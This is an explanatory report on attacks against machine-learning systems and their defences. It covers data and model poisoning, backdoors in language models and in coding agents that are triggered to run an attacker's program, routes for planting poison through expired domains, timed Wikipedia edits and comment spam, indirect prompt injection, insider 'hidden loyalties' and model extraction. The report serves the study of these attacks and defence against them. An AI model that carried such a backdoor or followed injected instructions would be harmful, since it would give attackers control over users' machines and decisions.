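# Information security of AI systems: attacks on models and training data, and defences built on domain knowledge

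## Where a machine-learning system can be attacked

Information security of AI systems means protecting machine-learning models, and the data and services around them, from people who want to copy, corrupt or disable them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer, which exposes it to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker who can alter the examples can change how the system behaves. Even without that access, an attacker may learn a good deal about the system's inner workings, or about the people whose records were used to train it, by sending it questions.

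Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field. Its taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also covers defences, most of which seem to work in practice but have not been proven to. Another proposed defence is to write down what people know about the field in which a system operates, such as physical laws or the rules of a payment network, and flag whatever contradicts it.

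### A fraud classifier, from data to answers

A program that picks out fraudulent card payments for a bank is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider or insider can read, change or query it.

The bank first collects records of past payments. Each record holds inputs (amount, country, hour) and a label, "fraudulent" or "legitimate", which the bank assigns mostly from customers' complaints. An insider at this stage could read or rewrite the records. An outsider can do less, but a fraudster with an account can make payments in a chosen pattern and never dispute them, and the bank will probably label them legitimate. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

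Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, formulate poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. The bank chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on all its training examples, both good and bad. The attacker chooses the bad examples so that the resulting model makes the largest possible error on the attacker's targets. The attacker may target every payment, which makes the classifier useless, or only a few.

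A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The fraudster might teach the classifier that any payment ending in 37 pence is legitimate. The classifier would handle all other payments as before, so routine tests would show nothing wrong. The attacker has to plant the association during training and later put the trigger into a live payment.

Next comes training. The numbers that a model learns here, which together determine its behaviour, are its weights. In the notation of Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a classifier F with weights ω receives training inputs X and labels Y, and training adjusts ω until F(ω, X) ≈ Y. A very small fraud classifier might use three inputs: the payment's size as a multiple of the customer's usual payment, whether the merchant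 is abroad (1 or 0), and the number of payments in the past hour. Say that training settles on weights of 0.4, 1.5 and 0.6, with a constant of −5. A payment of three times the usual size, made abroad, the fourth in an hour, then comes to

z = (0.4 × 3) + (1.5 × 1) + (0.6 × 4) − 5 = 0.1.

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this sum into a probability of fraud, here 0.52, and the bank blocks everything above 0.5.

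An attacker with access to the training stage could change the code instead of the data, such as the random number generator or a software library the bank downloaded. The bank may also start from a model that somebody else trained, which may already contain a backdoor. Draft federal guidance tells US banks to verify third-party models because a backdoor could manipulate fraud detection or credit scoring, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

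The bank then stores the weights in a file. Anyone who can read the file can copy the model, which is theft of weights, and anyone who can write to it can edit the model without touching any data. Setting the weight for foreign merchants from 1.5 to 0 would lower the probability in the example from 0.52 to 0.20, and the payment would go through. Vassilev and colleagues class direct changes to a model's parameters as model poisoning, but they leave conventional break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Their scheme therefore does not cover a thief who copies the file with a stolen password, although the bank's loss is the same.

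Finally, the classifier is deployed. It receives payments as queries and returns a score or a decision. Most outsiders have access to the system only at this stage, and they can use that access in several ways.

Attackers can look for inputs that mislead the classifier, which is called evasion. In its textbook form, the attacker seeks the smallest change δ to an input x that changes the classifier's decision: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). In the example above, cutting the payment from three times the customer's usual amount to twice that amount lowers z to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the bank lets it pass. The requirement that the change be small comes from work on images, where a human viewer should notice nothing. A fraudster has no such viewer to fool, but the altered payment must still be valid and bring in money. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro stress that attacks outside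 computer vision must satisfy such constraints to be a realistic threat. Attackers also don't need much mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

Attackers can also use queries to copy the model (model extraction), using its answers to work out the weights or to train a substitute that behaves similarly. Other attackers target the training data. They may try to find out whether it included a particular person's payments (membership inference), to reconstruct the contents of records, or to estimate a general property of the data, such as the share of customers with some sensitive characteristic. A model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, and this difference can reveal whether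 a record was in the training set.

Inputs to a deployed model can also flow back into its training data. Many banks, for example, would retrain such a classifier on recent payments. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter in this way. One attack can also aid another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) reviews work in which poisoning made membership inference easier, and in which an extracted copy of a model helped with the recovery of training data. In one case, though, a backdoor made later extraction less effective.

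### Goals and access

Security specialists usually classify harms as breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A system keeps its confidentiality if only authorised people can learn its weights and training data. It keeps its integrity if its answers serve its intended purpose rather than an attacker's, and its availability if legitimate users can get a usable service when they need it. Theft of weights, extraction and recovery of training data breach confidentiality. Evasion and backdoors breach integrity. Poisoning can breach integrity, by making a classifier err on a handful of chosen payments, or availability, by making it block half of all honest customers so that the service is effectively unavailable.

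Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where most security writing uses "confidentiality", and they cover confidential information about both the model and the people in the data. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, object that the NIST scheme describes the same attacks repeatedly under different goals, with three identifiers for model poisoning alone. They prefer to list eleven attacks by technique, with the possible effects of each. This is probably easier for practitioners to use, although the repetition in the NIST scheme reflects how one technique can serve several goals.

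How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on access. With full, or "white-box", access, the attacker knows the model's weights, design and training data. With query-only, or "black-box", access, the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, but knows little else. Many real cases lie in between. For example, a former employee of the bank may remember which inputs the classifier uses but not the weights. An attacker may also know the model without being able to change it. Someone who can read the weights file but not write to it can still test misleading payments against a private copy for as long as necessary before sending a real one.

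Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners anonymously in 2023 to find out which kinds of access exist in practice. Of these, 32.8% reported that third parties could both query their model and see its outputs, while 25.1% gave third parties no access to data, queries, weights or outputs. Training data was inaccessible to third parties in 71.6% of cases. The percentages are only rough, because they are self-reports from people recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and a quarter of the sample skipped at least one of the relevant questions. It still seems safe to conclude that outsiders can query models far more often than they can access the training data. Closed training data may still be vulnerable, however, because an attacker may be able to tamper with public data before a company collects it, and fewer than half of the practitioners with closed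 training data said they used no public sources. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models from third parties.

A defender also has to consider what the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion after testing them on weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. One team got around 13 such defences by tailoring its attacks to them. Tests against attackers who don't know the defence are therefore weak evidence that it works.

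### The same path for a language model

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, also has weights, training data and a stage at which it answers queries. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The main difference from the bank's fraud classifier, which has three weights and a constant, is scale. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text.

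Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of good example answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Attackers can poison the data in both phases, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of contributing to the pretraining data.

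A language model has a weakness at the query stage that the fraud classifier lacks, because it receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, as text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model will read, and may never need to contact the system directly. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which users get around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

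### Measuring a detector

Many defences are anomaly detectors, programs that flag events departing from a description of normal behaviour. The events could be card payments, new training records, or queries from a customer who seems to be copying the model. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 payments, of which 100 are harmful, with the following invented results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
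|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful events that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful, 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. Because harmless payments far outnumber fraudulent ones, even a 1% false-positive rate would give the bank's staff more than twelve false alarms for every fraud detected. Lowering that rate to 0.1% with the same recall would raise precision to about 44%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

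### Domain models

A detector needs a description of normal behaviour, which it commonly learns from past data. For example, a program may study last year's payments and flag any that look unlike them. This requires no theory of payments and can pick up patterns that no one thought to look for. However, it may flag harmless payments, such as those from a customer's first holiday abroad, and miss a patient thief who keeps to ordinary amounts. It also has the same weakness as the classifier it is meant to protect, because an attacker who can influence the past data can change what the detector treats as normal.

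A domain model is an explicit, checkable statement of what can or should happen in a field, which people write independently of the system they want to check. Some domain models consist of equations, such as the one stating that an account's closing balance equals its opening balance plus credits minus debits. Others consist of rules, such as a limit on withdrawals per day. A domain model can also be a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as links between named things, for example between a card terminal, the shop that owns it and the shop's city. A payment record that puts the same terminal in another country conflicts with the graph. A fourth kind is a list of the actions a program may take. Software that handles refunds, for example, might be allowed only to look up a payment and return money to the original card. An equation or rule that holds whenever a system works normally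 is called an invariant, and a violation means that something is wrong even if the cause is unclear.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), warns designers not to rely on a model to notice a jump in its own error rate. For systems that need constraints outside the model, it suggests options that include explicit if-then rules, but adds that such restrictions may limit how useful the machine-learning component is.

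A bank's records might show a card payment of £23.40 at a supermarket on the afternoon of Tuesday 3 March, made with a card issued on 10 March. A detector trained only on the amount, shop and time of day has no basis for flagging the payment, since all three are ordinary. But the payment is impossible because the card had not been issued yet, and a one-line rule comparing the two dates can catch it. Such a record might come from someone carelessly inserting forged examples into the training data.

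This example favours domain knowledge. A learned detector that received the card's age as an input might well flag a negative value too. The rule can also raise false alarms, for instance if a replacement card keeps its old number and the bank's database holds only the latest date of issue. A thief who uses a stolen card within its limits breaks no rule of this kind, and an attacker who knows the rule will forge a later date. Writing down and maintaining domain knowledge takes expert work, so its value depends on whether it reveals attacks that a detector the bank could train anyway would miss.

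## Poisoned web pages in language-model training

Crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies, collect much of the text used for pretraining, and archives such as Common Crawl make the copies freely available. Developers then extract the plain text from each page and discard whatever looks worthless. Text that an attacker plants on a page can do harm only if it survives these steps, the model learns from it, and post-training does not remove what the model learned. Researchers have mostly studied each of these stages separately, so judging the threat requires combining results from experiments with different designs.

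### Expired domains and timed edits

Early studies of poisoning usually assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and examined the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could alter it. They started with image datasets published as lists of web addresses and captions. Storage costs and copyright stop the publishers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them afresh. When a listed domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. For $60, the team could have controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. They bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. When they trained a model on a private copy of the dataset with 1,000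 images replaced, the attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack. Developers train on periodic snapshots of its articles, which the snapshot program copies in a fixed order. An attacker can therefore predict, usually to within half an hour, when the program will reach a given article, and vandalise it just beforehand. Editors may undo the change minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could affect 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate does not account for bans and limits on editing, which would probably keep the actual share well below that.

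Both attacks have fairly simple defences. A dataset's publisher can record a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes with any change to the file, and users can discard images that no longer match. This blocks the attack but also rejects images that somebody has only resized. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. Wikipedia could randomise the order of its snapshots, or hold each one for a day while editors remove vandalism. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison these datasets and found none. Hashes offer little protection for ordinary web pages, though, because they can only detect changes made after someone trusted a page, and nobody checks most pages in the first place.

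### 250 documents

Carlini and colleagues measured poison as a share of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to plant more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The amount of training text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. Repeats and some variation in the amount of text brought the total to 72 models.

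At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but otherwise the model wrote normally. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a chatbot useless whenever a chosen phrase appears, but not to make it lie or take actions.

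Two further experiments suggest that the result extends beyond gibberish. In one, the team continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

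### From a comment box to a training dataset

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data. An outsider has to get them there through the web, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often that would work for comments on other people's web pages. Their formula multiplies three probabilities:

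P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if the attacker can put text on it. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To estimate how often text extraction keeps comments, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own and ran the software that turns a page into plain text. The planted comments remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

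Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier of text quality passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying these gives 5.5%. The whole estimate is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%.) This may sound negligible, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

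If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n documents in the final dataset must try about n/p pages. For 250 documents, this gives 250 / 0.00134, or roughly 186,000 pages. If p is 0.15%, it gives about 167,000. Most attempts would end immediately because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated software can do.

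The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker in some respects. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments allowed posting without an account. An attacker restricted to those would need to try about 820,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments before a crawler arrived, but nobody knows how many, because the team posted only to websites it had set up itself. On the other hand, an attacker could target pages likely to pass the filters instead of choosing pages at random.

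The figure of 250 also comes from much longer documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. A set of 250 such comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words of poison, compared with 420,000 tokens in the original experiment. So 186,000 is an estimate of the number of pages needed to place 250 documents, and a working backdoor may well require more.

Graf and colleagues also found that advertisements, which seem an even easier way to buy space on other people's pages, almost never reach the training text. When a browser opens a page, a script runs an auction for the advertising space and loads the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running scripts, so it records an empty space. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. When the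 team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, about three quarters of the slots held advertisements, but in frames that browsers isolate from the rest of the page, so the text extractor could not read them. The few slots with readable text contained stray code or Google's own suggested links, which an advertiser does not control.

### A backdoor in a software agent

A poisoned model that acts on a computer could do much more damage than one that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time, so a fixed association between the trigger and the download would give lasting control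 over what happened on the victim's machine.

The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the association as a fact in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. The team then post-trained each model into an agent using only clean data, first with example answers, then with human preferences between answers, and finally with automatically marked command-line tasks.

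They also compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string of characters hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary string occurs naturally in the victim's work, so the attacker need not do anything after the model is released. The ordinary string here was a type of file path expected on a particular company's computers. The table shows the results for the prose design after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. "Any of 32" is the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

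| Parameters | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Ordinary string, any of 32 | Ordinary string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 32-attempt figures are relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once across many users, but they overstate the strength of a weak backdoor. Results also varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary string. The increase with model size is still large on either measure. The ordinary string also worked on file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

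Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models trained on the prose design chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the whole command in 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. None of the post-trained models produced the attacker's command on this test.

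The attack weakened sharply at lower doses. Hu and colleagues tested one 4-billion-parameter model at each dose, with the rare string as the trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. Success fell to 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01% and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, which corresponds to 2,500 poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tried.

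The 0.1% rate should also require about half a million documents, since 0.01% corresponded to 50,000. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to place that many. Comment spam therefore seems much more plausible as a way to deliver 250 documents than as a way to deliver the attack that reached 92.7%.

### Two apparent conflicts

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters, and on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. The experimental designs differ in several ways.

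| | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Preference for one brand, no trigger | Running the attacker's program after a trigger |
| Poison in the main runs | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
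| Amount of training text | Grows with the model | Grows with the model | The same for all sizes |
| Effect after post-training | Not tested for pretraining poison | Fades with size | Grows with size |

**Document counts and poison rates.** Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, but the same number failed at every size in the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues. The simplest explanation is that the agent's task was harder. Souly and colleagues' models only had to produce gibberish, while the agent had to reproduce a particular command in a suitable context, after extensive retraining. The agent documents were also much shorter, at around 200 tokens each, so 250 of them carried perhaps an eighth as much text. A constant number of documents may still be enough for each behaviour, with complicated behaviours needing a much larger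 number. Souly and colleagues leave this open, and the agent experiments can't settle it. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run, and neither the document count nor the poison rate explains the pattern.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the rate does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining data and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text relative to an unpoisoned model. Their results fit a power law:

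Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C ε^a

Smooth theories of training predict an exponent of a = 2. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean model is at the flat bottom of its error curve, that small move raises the error by an amount proportional to ε². But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Training that preserves more of these examples' influence also gives poison more influence. The exponent in this model depends on q, which is higher when extreme examples are rarer. It is q/(q + 2) when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful. With q = 4, cutting the poison rate tenfold would reduce the damage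 by a factor of about 4.6 in the first case and 32 in the second. It is still a hypothesis that this model applies to real language models.

This law probably does not contradict the 250-document result. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger. More clean text does help repair damage to the model's general quality, because every clean document trains the same predictions that the poison disrupts.

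Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments could make a model prefer one company to a rival, such as one car maker to another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the 65-million-parameter model and 19.0 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. After clean post-training, the increases shrank to 7.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. Post-training removed more of the effect from the larger model, whereas the agent backdoor was much stronger in larger models.

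The measures don't explain this, because the agent backdoor also grew with size when Hu and colleagues counted single attempts. The trigger is a more likely reason. A preference with no trigger can affect any answer about the two companies, and training on good general answers may weaken it. Clean post-training data is unlikely to pair the trigger with a better response, so nothing corrects the backdoor directly. Post-training may even have helped it. The 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary string before they learned the format of an agent's conversation, and on 92.0% after the first stage of post-training.

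The form of the poison may also matter. For each pair of companies, Graf and colleagues took their poison from 40 short questions and answers, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics. Varied documents may teach a model a general rule, while repeated ones may teach it specific wording. When Hu and colleagues used imitation conversations, which are closer to questions and answers, success at 4 billion parameters with the ordinary string fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Even then, success did not fade with model size, so form can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also covered different ranges of model sizes, and no one has yet varied these features one at a time. Until someone does, it seems unwise to assume either that larger models lose the poison's effect in post-training or that they always retain more of it.

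### Poisoning as protest

Some people already poison training data deliberately and openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 that discussed concrete actions against AI. Many concerned tools that alter images so that models learn the wrong things from them. One such tool, Nightshade, was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. Only 151 posts concerned other kinds of data poisoning. Most of these discussed either poisoning training data in general or Poison Fountain, a service that sends crawlers normal-looking text and code containing deliberate errors. Crawler tarpits, a related type of tool, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time and bandwidth.

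Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, the dataset that Hu and colleagues used for pretraining. They did not show that this material had harmed any model. If general damage depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned, as Halder and colleagues found, protesters would need far more text than this to make a large model noticeably worse, though attacking a narrow target would take less.

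People who poison web pages mostly do so because they object to companies using creative work without consent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts this grievance but warns of collateral damage. It argues that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed than the big chatbots because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. This is plausible, and the cases of domain-knowledge defences later in this report include a poisoned medical model.

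### Why filters miss ordinary prose

The protest tools can also be used to test filters, because their operators know what they planted. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of it. They then ran the code through the filters developed for StarCoder2, a model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of tarpit pages passed the filters for ordinary text, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%.

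These filters check the form of a document: its length, its repetition and symbols, and whether it resembles text that people consider good. This works well against gibberish and spam, but a false statement in good English has the same form as a true one. If the two get the same scores, no threshold can separate them. The comment experiment shows this fairly directly. Once comment pages had been converted to plain text, the Dolma 3 filters removed 94.5% of those with planted comments and 92.8% of those with natural ones, so they detected poison hardly better than discarding pages at random would.

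Programs designed to find unusual examples have similar trouble. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on a fine-tuning dataset of mathematics questions and answers, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The detectors flagged the most anomalous 2%, roughly as many examples as were poisoned. Most versions of the detectors caught no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.378, so it probably caught a little over a third. The poisoned examples were on topic, well written and free of obviously harmful content.

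The prose design of Hu and colleagues has the same advantage. A developer can search for imitation conversations by their formatting, but a paragraph of technical documentation with one malicious sentence has no such distinctive formatting. Using an ordinary string as the trigger removes the remaining clue, because the string could appear in normal text. The prose design was also more effective than the imitation conversations.

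False alarms matter less here than in the bank's fraud system, because web text is plentiful and a developer can do without some good pages. Missed poison is the main difficulty. A filter that catches 90% of planted documents forces the attacker to plant ten times as many, which would raise the number of attempted pages from 186,000 to 1.86 million. That is a real burden, but automated software makes it easier to manage. Graf and colleagues suggest looking at where text comes from instead. Developers could remove comment sections before filtering, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare successive copies of a page and treat new comments with suspicion. These measures don't depend on how well the attacker writes, but they do nothing about poison on a website the attacker owns.

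### Rewriting the training text

Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which could also remove poison. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph. Gibberish intended to disable a model survived in 1.2% of documents. In poison that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the harmful content in 70.0%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

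Rewriting would therefore probably stop the gibberish attack and should often break a backdoor that relies on a strange string of characters. It does far less against false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's meaning. For the same reason, a trigger that is an ordinary string described in normal prose might well survive, though neither Graf and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested this.

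The best results for rewriting come from fine-tuning. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) gave the rewriting model several harmless examples similar to each training example, to steer it towards safe wording. Across five backdoor attacks and four language models, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. The rate was 40.2% for rewriting without the harmless examples, 49.0% for CleanGen, which screens the finished model's output as it is generated, and 68.6% for CROW, which changes the training procedure. In a timing test, rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen took almost 34.

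A success rate of 30.7% is still high for a backdoor, and Halloran and Bhatt used existing attacks not adapted to the defence. An attacker who expected paraphrasing could choose a trigger based on meaning, which the rewriter would preserve. The costs were also measured on small fine-tuning datasets. Rewriting a whole pretraining dataset would take much more work, and the rewriting model could introduce errors.

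### Audits and insiders

If poison gets past the filters, a developer can still examine the finished model. The agent experiments showed that standard tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Inspecting every command might work slightly better. On some tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in up to 0.06% of attempts, so an auditor who checked 10,000 attempts might see it up to six times. But the agents never produced it on the standard command-line test, and an auditor who saw it would still have to recognise it as suspicious. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, a defence that depends on written rules about what agents may do.

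Asking a model about a false claim can mislead an auditor, even when the poison needs no trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained existing models on false statements about capital cities, then had them play a game in which a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to select one of eight cities. At the higher dose, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct questions, but the game selected it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The opposite error, in which a model answers the direct question correctly but the poison still changes its choice in the game, matters more for an audit. At a lower dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

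A real rumour had the same effect. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users claimed there had been more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires in general and charged 24 with lighting them deliberately. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Some of the answers repeated the story without the false number, so an auditor who checked only for the number would have missed them.

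An insider is harder to catch than an anonymous commenter, because an insider may add data after the filters have run and study the audits in advance. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers a future employee or intruder who gives a powerful model a hidden loyalty, possibly activated by a password. It recommends that companies audit finished models, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keep a tamper-proof record of everything the model trained on. The author expects that audits without such a record will eventually be inadequate, mainly because an auditor cannot guess an arbitrary password. The note proposes experiments to test this prediction but reports none.

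A complete record would expose training data that an insider had added outside the normal process, and it would let auditors search for possible passwords. Forethought also suggests keeping some details of filters and audits secret from most staff, so that an insider can't keep adjusting the poison until it passes. The record helps less against poison from the web, which enters through the normal process and looks like any other page.

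## Working out a model's parameters from its answers

Model extraction can produce an exact copy, with the same parameters as the original, or a substitute, whose parameters may be completely different. Large-scale distillation of language models produces substitutes. An exact copy of a bank's fraud classifier gives the same answer as the original for every payment, but a substitute that agrees with the original on 95% of ordinary payments may still differ on the unusual payments a fraudster wants to make.

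A copied model can behave exactly like the original without having an identical list of parameters. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of parameters but not the outputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the goal of extraction as an equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every possible input.

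### Three queries for three unknowns

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little work an exact copy can take. Their simplest target was logistic regression, the type of model in the bank's fraud classifier, which turns a weighted sum z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees p can reverse the formula:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

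When a logistic regression model returns a probability p, its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough.

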